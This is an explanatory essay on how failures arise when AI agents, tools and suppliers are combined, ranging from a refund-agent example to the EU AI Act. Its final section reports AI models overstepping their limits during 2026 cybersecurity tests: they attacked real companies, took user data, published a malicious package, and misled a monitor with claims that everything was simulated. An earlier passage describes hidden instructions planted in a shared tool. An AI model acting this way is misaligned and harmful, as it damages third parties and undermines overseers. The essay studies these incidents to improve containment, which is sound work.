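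*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures among agents that discuss a problem over several rounds. It allows more than one label per failed run because causes can interact. The classification is based on runs that ended in a wrong answer, but the same faults may also occur in runs that end well. An engineer can therefore use it to help diagnose a failure, but not to estimate how likely a given fault is to cause one.

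Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, supplied the missing comparison with a single agent. They tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, among them financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. Each model ran as a single agent and in four kinds of team:

- In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers together without comparing them.
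- In centralised teams, a coordinating agent divided up the work and checked the results.
- In decentralised teams, the agents debated with one another.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator as well as some direct contact between the agents.

The prompts, tools and computing budgets stayed the same, so that differences in the results would come from the arrangement.

Teams of agents did much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others. On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded on 63% of tasks against 35% for a single agent, a relative gain of 81%. The agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations in parallel. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded on 57%, centralised teams on 28% and independent teams on 17%, a relative loss of 70% for the independent teams. A single agent can make one object in the game in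 three moves in a fixed order, but the centralised teams split such jobs into needless subtasks and used part of their budget on messages about them. Across all tasks and types of team, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3%.

The study's best-known figures are that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These are estimates, based on the text the agents generated, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent teams fail seventeen times as often as a single agent. The more familiar measure, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3 in the paper. Independent teams completed 37% of all tasks and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

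The figure of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains that if n agents each do a separate subtask and the result is wrong whenever any of them is wrong, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. The teams in the main comparison had at most four members, so under this limit the ratio could not exceed four. Kim and colleagues also found that, after accounting for other measures of coordination, the amplification factor had no statistically significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.658).

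Their data contain some of the strongest evidence that combining agents can help. In teams whose members checked one another's work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. But the checking took effort, and centralised teams completed 46.3% of tasks overall, almost exactly the single agent's rate.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows more clearly why the whole is hard to derive from its parts. On a web-browsing benchmark, a centralised team made up only of a strong Anthropic model scored 0.32. Replacing the coordinator with a weaker Anthropic model raised the score to 0.42, but the same change lowered the score with OpenAI's and Google's models. Nobody could have predicted this from the models' separate results, because the stronger coordinator would have looked like the better choice every time. The finding comes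 from a single benchmark, and its cause is unknown.

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict success at tasks with a formula. A version based on the model's general capability score, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36% of the variation in performance between held-back configurations. Adding many further terms, including measurements taken from the running teams, raised this only to 37%. The full formula did better at ranking, and picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. Facts about the parts are therefore informative and may be enough to choose a design, but they leave most of the variation in performance unexplained. The study also measured success at tasks rather than harm, which is rarer and probably harder to predict.

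### A component without a specification

In some fields engineers do derive the behaviour of a whole from its parts, and with mathematical certainty. Their method is assume-guarantee reasoning. Every part comes with a conditional promise: if its inputs meet a stated assumption, its outputs will meet a stated guarantee. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨B⟩ for a part M that turns any input satisfying A into an output satisfying B. Two parts then combine as follows:

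if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ M₂ ⟨C⟩, then ⟨A⟩ M₁ followed by M₂ ⟨C⟩

In the refund agent, the framework might guarantee that it passes on every amount as a whole number of cents if the model's request is in the right format. The payment tool might guarantee that it credits exactly the amount it receives if that amount is a whole number of cents. An engineer who has verified both guarantees separately can conclude that a properly formatted request for $120 credits $120, without running the two parts together. When the parts form a loop, with each one's output feeding the other, the proof shows that both guarantees hold at the start and that, if they have held up to any given step, they also hold at the next.

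The method suits hardware well. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has a finite set of possible inputs, and its designers can state the correct output for each. They may need to assume only that the incoming signals are steady before the clock ticks. Software can then prove that the output is guaranteed to be correct for all inputs, without trying them one by one, and the design does not change after manufacture. If the next circuit relies only on that guarantee, its designers don't need to know how the adder works.

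A language model lacks almost everything that such a proof requires. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, explains why for learned components in general. A conventional component has a written functional specification, whereas a learned component is specified by its training examples, which are always incomplete because they can never include every possible input. Engineers have to assume that when an input falls between two examples, the component's response will fall between the two correct responses. Mathematical methods can certify some narrow properties, such as resistance to very small changes in an image, but they do not scale to large neural networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

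The report mostly covers vision systems in vehicles and robots, but the problem is at least as serious for a model that takes free text. The retailer would have to specify which messages the model handles correctly, as the assumption, and a property the output always satisfies, as the guarantee; "usually follows the refund policy" is not enough for a proof.

Engineers could respond with probabilistic guarantees. Suppose that each of twenty parts keeps its guarantee at least 99% of the time when its input is valid. The chances of failure add up to at most 20%, so the chain succeeds at least 80% of the time, even if the failures are not independent. This derivation is valid, and useful when the individual rates are high enough, but each 99% has to hold for the inputs that the neighbouring parts actually send. A laboratory that tests its model on benchmark questions has not tested it on the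 retailer's prompts, policy passages and customers. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.45 between their models' general capability score, which summarises results on standard benchmarks, and the same models' average success as single agents with tools.

It is better to assume no guarantee about the model and build the guarantees into the ordinary software around it. Suppose the finance department wants to limit refunds to $200 per return without approval, but the software's rule only limits each unapproved payment to $200. An engineer who tries to prove that the agent stays within the department's limit must assume that the model requests at most one payment per return, which no part of the system guarantees. The failed proof shows, without any testing, that the agent could exceed the limit by splitting a refund into several payments. If the rule is changed to check the total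 of all payments for the same return, the engineer can prove that the limit holds for any model, however unreliable.

This objection holds for every harm that someone can state precisely and block with ordinary code, but not for others. No short program can decide whether a reply misleads a grieving customer or whether an explanation of the refund policy is fair, so for properties like these the retailer depends on the model's own behaviour.

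### Parts that change without notice

A derivation is only as current as the facts it starts from. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode shows how quickly those facts can change. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. It did not announce the April update proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Within five days of the start of the rollout, ChatGPT users had received the new model, then a new system prompt intended to restrain it, and then the beginning of a return to the old model. (Suppliers' wider habits of silence are a subject in their own right.)

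Unlike ordinary ChatGPT users, companies that build on a model can often choose a dated version that the supplier promises not to change, and keep it until they are ready to test another. This protects them from silent changes to the model, but only until the supplier retires that version. Kim and colleagues could not run one of their nine models on two of the six benchmarks because Anthropic had retired it in February 2026. The retailer's own staff also change the system, for instance when they rewrite the refund policy, and they may not think of an edited document as a new version of the software.

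End-to-end tests go out of date when a system changes, just as component tests do, so change alone is not an argument for testing the whole. But a change causes more work when the parts lack full specifications. If a part has a reliable specification, an engineer who replaces it needs to check only that the new part meets the same specification, and every conclusion that relied on it remains valid. A language model has no full specification to check against. Its replacement may match the old model on every benchmark and still phrase its payment requests differently, so the retailer has to test the assembled agent again. Frequent change is therefore a problem mostly because the specification is missing, since engineers know how to handle change in systems whose parts are well specified.

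### An open environment

The last premise concerns what lies outside the system. Even an engineer who understood all six parts perfectly would also need to know what customers will send the system. The National Academies call a setting "open world" when a system will encounter things that are new to it, even while operating within its intended conditions. A self-driving car will encounter a kind of vehicle that did not exist when its designers collected their data. The refund agent will encounter a new kind of fraud, a product recall, or customers whose own AI assistants write their complaints.

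Designers can try to limit the situations a system has to handle. They can restrict the refund agent to orders from the past thirty days, accept requests in only two languages and pass everything unusual to a person. But the system then needs a detector to recognise inputs outside its intended range, and if that detector is itself learned, it makes errors too. The National Academies report explains that such a model learns only the features its training task required, so it may miss a new input that differs in other ways. Engineers can estimate the detector's error rate by testing it on novel examples they have held back, but the estimate assumes that those examples are typical of future surprises. According to the report, nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

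Limits on an agent's actions are more dependable than limits on its inputs. The refund agent may receive any message, but it can affect the world only through a few tools, and a payment tool that blocks a second payment for the same return will block it whatever the customer wrote. For harms that can occur only through such restricted tools, the openness of the environment matters much less than the premise suggests.

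A checkpoint has to be in the right place, and people adapt to where it is. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) observes that threats and users' behaviour keep changing after testing ends, and that testing before release cannot anticipate every problem. Once customers know that refunds up to $200 need no approval, a dishonest one can buy a set of pans as four orders of $190 and claim a refund on each. A $200 cap on each return or each order would let all four refunds through.

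## Risk at the boundaries between suppliers

Four of the refund agent's six parts come from other companies. If the retailer had built all six itself, with the same code and connections, an engineer who wondered whether the model might split refunds could examine its training, ask the colleague who wrote the payment tool how it treats two payments for one return, and change either part. With outside suppliers, she can't see inside four of the parts or change them without the supplier's help, so interaction failures are harder to find and repair. Some hazards, such as a supplier cutting off access to a part, would hardly exist inside one company.

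### What each company knows and assumes

Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that a company in an AI supply chain can usually see and control only the components it manages itself. This leaves gaps in what each company knows, even if none of them hides anything. In the refund agent, the laboratory knows how it trained the model, but not that the retailer has connected it to a $200 rule. The payment company receives two valid requests for $175 and has no record of the coffee machine being refunded. The retailer has all the payment records but can't find out why the model splits refunds.

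More openness would help only to a degree. Neumann and Singh note that even if a laboratory publishes its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the software around the model may remain closed. Disclosure can also help attackers, because someone who has read the safety instructions in a system prompt can tailor a jailbreak to those instructions.

Two companies can also document their products correctly but each leave out an assumption. Suppose a payment tool ignores a repeated request if it carries the same identification number as the original. The payment company assumes that anyone who retries a request will reuse the number. The framework company generates a new number for every attempt because it assumes that payment tools detect duplicates in some other way. If the connection drops just after the tool credits a customer $120, the framework retries with a new number and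 the customer receives $240 in total. Each company has tested retries, but only with a simulated partner that behaved as the company expected.

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields rather than free text. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent to arrange a contractor's trip to Sydney. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. On a form, the empty field for the departure airport would have stopped the booking. But two companies may still use the same field to mean different things. For example, one may use "authorised" to mean that a manager has approved a payment, and the other to mean that the customer's card is valid.

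Departments within one company also misunderstand each other, but a common manager can impose a definition, and an investigator can read all their logs. Separate companies may have records that don't fit together, and neither company can reverse a payment or recall data on its own once the other has received it.

### When a supplier withdraws a component

A laboratory that supplies thousands of companies can't run each company's agent before updating a model. The retailer can protect itself for a while by staying on the version it already uses, but that doesn't help if the laboratory cuts off access altogether.

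On Friday 17 April 2026, the Argentine financial technology company Belo lost access to Claude. Its technology chief, Pato Molina, wrote on X that Anthropic had shut down all of the company's more than 60 accounts for no apparent reason. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes a message in which Anthropic said that automated systems had detected many signs of policy violations and a team had reviewed them. Molina said that he had no idea which policy Belo had broken and that he could appeal only through a Google Form. Staff lost a tool they needed for their work, along with its connections to other software and their conversation histories.

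*Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that access returned after 15 hours, but that it was unclear whether Anthropic restored it on its own initiative or because of the bad publicity. Molina wrote, "Apparently, it was a false positive," which is his own account rather than a published finding by Anthropic.

Davis and colleagues cite the case as a warning about integration. They write that it disrupted service for more than 60 of Belo's "downstream accounts", which suggests that customers lost a service. But Molina's original post refers to the company's own accounts, and both news reports describe employees who could not work, with no mention of harm to Belo's customers. The case shows that a supplier can withdraw a component overnight, but it is not an example of a deployed product failing as a result.

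Molina advised never relying on a single option. For the refund agent, keeping a second model in reserve would be expensive, because the retailer would have to test the whole agent with each model and repeat the tests whenever either one changed. If it skipped the tests for the reserve model, switching to that model during an outage could restore refunds but cause the agent to split some of them.

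### One supplier behind many systems

Davis and colleagues describe a market in which a few providers supply models that other companies build into millions of systems. If a hundred retailers use the same model for their agents, an update could cause every agent to start splitting refunds on the same morning, whereas agents built on different models would probably develop faults at different times.

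Components from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. The retailer may not know how varied its suppliers are, since the vendor of the content filter may have built it on a model from the same laboratory.

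Companies can share tools as well as models. Reid and colleagues imagine a server that hosts tools for agents at many organisations. An attacker alters one tool so that its normal output also contains hidden instructions, and within hours agents at dozens of otherwise unconnected companies are following them. A problem on this scale starts to resemble systemic risk, and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) at Oxford describes AI supply chains as a new dimension of that risk.

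A shared supplier also has advantages, because it can repair a fault for all its customers at once and can afford more testing than most of them. Variety among suppliers is an unreliable defence. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, an OpenAI model there invented a list of 93 contacts. An Anthropic model created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

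### How a cascade works

Neumann and Singh use the term "cascade" for the process by which components affect one another through a series of inputs and outputs. In everyday use, the word suggests one failure setting off the next. Their cascade doesn't require any failure, because one component can amplify, weaken or cancel the effect of another while each does its job. Their main example is a mental-health chatbot that a company offers to its employees:

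1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
2. The company's database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late-night work.
3. An outside service assesses whether she is in a mental-health crisis, and its answer is yes.
4. The company's server sends a crisis plan and the background information to a language model.
5. The model generates a therapeutic reply to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on her.

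The employee had mentioned a moment of stress. The database supplied relevant messages, and the model's reply suited the plan it received. The outside service might have given a different answer if it had received only her sentence.

The harm also depends on what the company does with that answer. Suppose 1,000 employees use the chatbot in a month and five are in a crisis, and the service detects 95% of crises but also flags 2% of everyone else. It will flag about five people in a crisis and twenty who are not. If a counsellor reads each alert, as the supplier may have expected, the false alarms lead to twenty unnecessary conversations. If the company has connected the alerts directly to its reporting system, the service is just as accurate, but four out of five formal reports concern someone who was not in a crisis.

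Responsibility is also divided, a problem Neumann and Singh call the stakeholder cascade. The company could stop filing reports automatically. The supplier could make its service less sensitive, but the service would then miss more real crises. Choosing between these remedies requires knowing both the service's error rates and the consequences of an alert, and there may be no single party that knows both. An agent that chooses its own tools makes the problem harder, because the chain of components can change from one request to the next.

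Auditors who tested only the language model would find a suitable reply to a crisis. Testing the whole chatbot could reveal the unnecessary report, but Neumann and Singh warn that it often could not show which components had caused it. They want auditors to trace how data changes as it passes between components. Their objection is more serious for tests of the model alone than for end-to-end tests, which would at least reveal the harm, and the company could trace its cause afterwards.

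The paper does not measure how often cascades cause harm. Its definition also covers almost any system with connected parts, including those that work well, so finding a cascade does not show that a system is dangerous. The concept is more useful for deciding what an auditor should trace.

### Who is able to test the whole

Reid and colleagues sort systems of several agents into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

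Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can test the whole system. It can assemble the agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and let them interact over many rounds. It can also introduce faults, such as a delayed reply or a contradictory result from a tool. A system still belongs in this tier if an outside laboratory runs the model, because the organisation has authority over how the system works. The retailer can therefore test its refund agent despite the four suppliers. It needs a version of the payment tool that moves no real money, but it can enter a $350 return and add up the payments without seeing inside the model.

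The retailer can leave this tier without noticing, for example when a customer asks her own AI assistant to pursue a refund. The system then includes an agent that the retailer does not govern.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, as sellers might in an online marketplace. No participant can test the whole system by itself, because it can't inspect the others' agents or copy them into its sandbox. They can test it together if their agreement requires joint tests and someone provides a shared environment. Otherwise each participant must simulate the others' agents, for instance with copies of its own agents, and the test is only as accurate as its guesses about them.

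Joint testing also depends on whether the participants want to find problems. Pricing agents can settle on high prices by observing one another, without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues note that the companies deploying such agents typically gain from this at consumers' expense. Sellers therefore have little reason to design a test that would reveal the problem. The marketplace's operator has more reason to test for it, unless it earns a share of each sale.

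In *open environments*, agents meet unknown counterparts, no common authority governs them, and nobody can test the whole system. A company can have testers play a hostile counterpart and see how its own agent responds. It can't establish what a stranger's agent is unable to do, because an ability that never appears in testing may still exist. Test results also go out of date quickly. A booking agent that passed its tests among a handful of competitors may face dozens six months later.

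The second and third tiers matter less now than they may in future. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected several agents by design, so most deployments had an organisation that could have tested the whole system. The more pressing problem was whether anyone was required to test it.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own systems. Its provider must document it and give those companies enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission's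 AI Office, evaluate the model and reduce the risks.

The main duties for AI systems depend on how the system is used. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must manage its risks and test it before putting it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, another company takes over the provider's role if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Davis and colleagues report that it is still unclear how large an integrator's modification must be to trigger these duties.

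The Act also requires suppliers of a high-risk system's tools and components to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest.

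In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. Its summary, together with those of the European Commission, the National Law Review and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives these dates:

| Date | What begins to apply |
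|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines; most duties of transparency towards the public |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
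| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment, education and credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Davis and colleagues repeat Carey's criticism that the Act concentrates on the risks of general-purpose models and neglects the systems companies build on them. They say only two of its duties apply directly to general-purpose AI systems: the provider must mark outputs as artificial in machine-readable form and cooperate with the authorities.

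This goes too far as a description of the whole Act, because the high-risk rules apply to systems and require tests of them. It is fair as of October 2026, when the Commission can already fine model providers but the duties for high-risk systems are more than a year away. It will also remain fair for many ordinary products. Paying refunds is not a high-risk use, so the Act requires the retailer to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, but not to test whether the six parts work safely together. If the retailer also let the agent decide which customers could buy on credit, it would probably have to test that system, though only from December 2027.

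### Upstream duties and integrators' duties

The argument for placing duties on the suppliers of models is that a few laboratories can correct a fault that would otherwise reach millions of systems, and only they have full access to the training data and the model. Davis and colleagues object that integrators may bear responsibility for failures although they have little control over the technology they depend on. A small retailer cannot make a large laboratory explain an update, and it has few other suppliers to switch to. A legal duty to inform customers would give the retailer information that it is too small to obtain by bargaining.

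The argument for placing duties on integrators is that harm depends on how a model is used. The laboratory doesn't know about the $200 limit, so no test of the model alone would show that splitting a refund is a problem. The retailer chose the tools, the permissions and the limit, and it can close the gap by changing its own rule. If laboratories had to answer for everything their customers built, they would probably watch those customers more closely and suspend more of them on suspicion. Belo lost 15 hours because of a suspicion that appears to have been mistaken.

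These arguments support different but compatible duties. Only the supplier can report what has changed in its component, so if the law required tests from the retailer but no information from its suppliers, the retailer would not know when an update had made its results obsolete. Even with that information, the retailer might never discover the split refund unless the law also required it to test the finished system with its own data and limits, which only the integrator can do.

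The case of the customer who received $240 is harder to plan for, because each company made a reasonable assumption that it didn't write down. Written agreements between suppliers and providers could reveal such assumptions, but the Act requires them only for high-risk systems. For its refund agent, the retailer has to ask both companies how their products handle a repeated request. It should also check their answers by cutting the connection just after a test payment and counting the refunds that arrive.

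## The cybersecurity evaluation incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. All four companies had hired the same supplier, Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. Anthropic has published the most detail about its own cases, enough to work out which conditions had to coincide for the break-ins to happen and which company controlled each condition.

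Laboratories run cybersecurity evaluations before releasing a model to find out how much it could help an attacker. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. The test setup is itself an AI system, with a model, a harness, a prompt, a network and people who monitor the logs. Irregular built the simulated networks, and Anthropic supplied the model and, by its own account, the prompt.

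### Four incidents in seven runs

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents across six runs.

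That search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling records for an outside review. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. The larger scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

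- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, within an hour. The model also got into a security company's database.
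- An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down after 24 hours. It went looking for the machine and broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped after identifying the company as real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January, accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task and couldn't, then took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

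Such events were rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the supplier's own account from August, puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The internet connection was already open, so the models didn't have to defeat any barrier to reach it. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against confusing such out-of-scope behaviour with an escape from a sandbox.

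### How the conditions combined

More conditions contributed to the Opus 4.7 incident than to any of the others. Irregular had invented a company name for the exercise without noticing that it matched a real website's address. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machine it ran on was connected to the internet. The model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the real company.

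The model wrote in its reasoning that the website was real but also part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. Both reasons would have been sound in a sealed environment. The safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released models were off, and nobody stopped the run. The attack ended when the website's server stopped responding.

| Condition | Who controlled it | Incidents |
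|---|---|---|
| A prompt stating that there was no internet access | Anthropic | All four |
| An open path from the test environment to the internet | Irregular, which built the environment; Anthropic relied on its configuration | All four |
| A fictional target that shared its name with a real website | Irregular | Opus 4.7 |
| A target that the model could not reach or break into | Irregular; in the January run, the model itself cut off the target, and a fault in Anthropic's harness kept it from quitting | Opus 4.7, research model, Opus 4.6 |
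| No cyber safeguards on the model | Anthropic, by design | All four |
| Only partial review of the logs | Both companies | All four |

Neither company controlled the security of the real website. According to Irregular, the site lacked several common protections, and most leading models could easily have broken into it.

Most of these conditions are harmless or even necessary by themselves. A laboratory has to switch off the safeguards to measure what a model can do. In a sealed environment, the statement about the internet is true and an unlucky name does no damage. Some tests need a real connection, as Irregular argues, because real attackers use the internet. The danger came from combining a connected network with a prompt written for a sealed one. Apparently nobody was assigned to compare the prompt with the network, just as no part of the refund agent was assigned to enforce the limit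 on each return.

Whether this was an interaction failure in the strict sense depends on what the two companies had agreed. Anthropic attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". If so, each company may have built its part correctly according to its own assumption, as with the payment tool and the framework that refunded $240. But Anthropic also calls the connection a misconfiguration, and Irregular writes that it made internet access available unintentionally. By that account, the environment was a faulty component, and one that met its specification would have removed the hazard. Neither company has published the specification, so outsiders can't settle the question.

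### Removing one condition at a time

Without a path from the environment to the internet, none of the seven runs could have harmed anyone outside it. No other change would have guaranteed this. A different name for the fictional company would probably have protected the website that Opus 4.7 attacked, but the other three incidents involved no such coincidence of names.

Anthropic used resampling to find out what a better prompt might have done. Researchers went back to a chosen point in a recorded run, edited the text in the model's context, and let the model continue from there many times. With no edits, Opus 4.7 acted against the real website in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate (67%), which is unsurprising because the model already described the website as real. A notice on the website that access was not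 permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was read-only. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

A clear boundary therefore mattered more for Opus 4.7 than accurate information about the connection. Anthropic says none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope, but Irregular says the instructions included the internal addresses where the model would find its target. Both statements can be true, because giving a model those addresses doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere.

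A boundary in the opening prompt might still have failed. In an experiment with Mythos 5, a reminder to stay within the listed systems stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions since its opening prompt when it found the real company.

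Giving the models a way to quit would probably have prevented two of the incidents. Researchers replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken down. The model ended the task in every replay, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The Opus 4.6 version tried to end its task as soon as it found its target unreachable, and seven more times later, but the command did not work. Mythos 5 chose the malicious package to reach a target that was still running, so a working target would not have been enough to prevent that incident.

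Leaving the safeguards on would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but it would also have ended the tests. The filters reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), probably because the instructions described an attack. A narrower safeguard that checks each action separately would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, and reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in these runs.

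Reading the logs after a break-in can prevent the next one. The Opus 4.6 version reached the internet in January by the same path that the research model used months later, so a reviewer who noticed it at the time could have had the path closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Anthropic also couldn't rely on the victims to detect the break-ins, because neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed anything.

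A complete review might have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. When Anthropic tried one of its language-model monitors on that run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated. With those statements removed, it flagged about half.

### What a check before the first run would have found

A tester could easily have found the open connection without running a model, by trying to load an ordinary public website from inside the environment. The connection was presumably open in every run, but the attacks were so rare that a few dozen trial runs would probably not have produced one.

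The research model could reach the internet only through the target machines, which were connected to it but should not have been. A tester who checked for internet access only from the model's own machine might therefore have concluded that the environment was sealed. Testing the assembled environment means checking from every machine the model might come to control, including the ones it is supposed to break into.

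Comparing the result with the prompt would have exposed the false statement about internet access, which nobody could have found from the prompt alone. Searching for the fictional company's name would have revealed the real website, if it existed by then. Irregular usually runs this search and says it failed to identify the match. Because anyone can register a website later, it now proposes to repeat the search before each run.

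The research model's target worked normally for its first 24 hours, so a brief check would not have found the problem. An engineer could have found it without running a test, by comparing the 24-hour limit with the length of the runs, which took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The target in the January incident also worked until the model disabled it, but a tester who tried the command for ending the task would have learned that the command was broken.

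Nobody needed a check to discover that the safeguards were off, but a rehearsal could have tested the monitoring. A tester could have made one harmless connection to an outside website and waited to see whether anyone noticed.

A single check before the first run would soon have been out of date. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations for each release, with varying settings and a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Each change of settings can open a path that was closed at the last check, so Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, among other new rules.

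### One supplier and four laboratories

Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed it six days later. The circumstances closely resemble those of the Opus 4.7 incident. OpenAI's models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and the fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model exploited a basic weakness in that site, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular has identified no effects beyond the site's own data.

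Meta confirmed a similar breach the next day. A Meta spokesperson told CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let Muse Spark, one of Meta's models, reach the internet, where it exploited a weakness in another company's systems (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. In one case, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the real company had the same name as the fictional company in the test. In the other two, the model found credentials in public repositories. Willison notes that Google knew about the break-ins in July but confirmed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's reason was that its safety checks had worked as intended, since Gemini stopped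 by itself each time.

These cases illustrate the risk of a shared supplier. One company's configuration error affected four competing laboratories. Using different models gave little protection, because several of them mistook the same website for part of the exercise. Inside the real company's systems, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left there.

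Irregular concludes that all the disclosures refer to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". It attributes the name match to a human oversight, and most of the other problems to how it controlled internet access. Because the website was so easy to exploit, it considers the incident uninformative about any particular model. It plans to document each test's assumptions more clearly with its customers and to publish a paper on good practice.

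The claim about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents came from a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, also criticised the claim in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one. He found three different explanations of the name match in Irregular's post: a mistake in the search, a website too obscure to find, and websites that appear after a test is designed. Checking names again before each run would directly address only the last of these. Irregular did not publish the total number of incidents across its customers, which remains unknown.

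### The dispute over the cause

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.) The company argued that the models had received false information about the internet, and that it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its most recent, had stopped after identifying a real company.

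A month later, in its September assessment, Anthropic still blamed operational security but added two alignment failures. The first was biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. The second was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that the July statement had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

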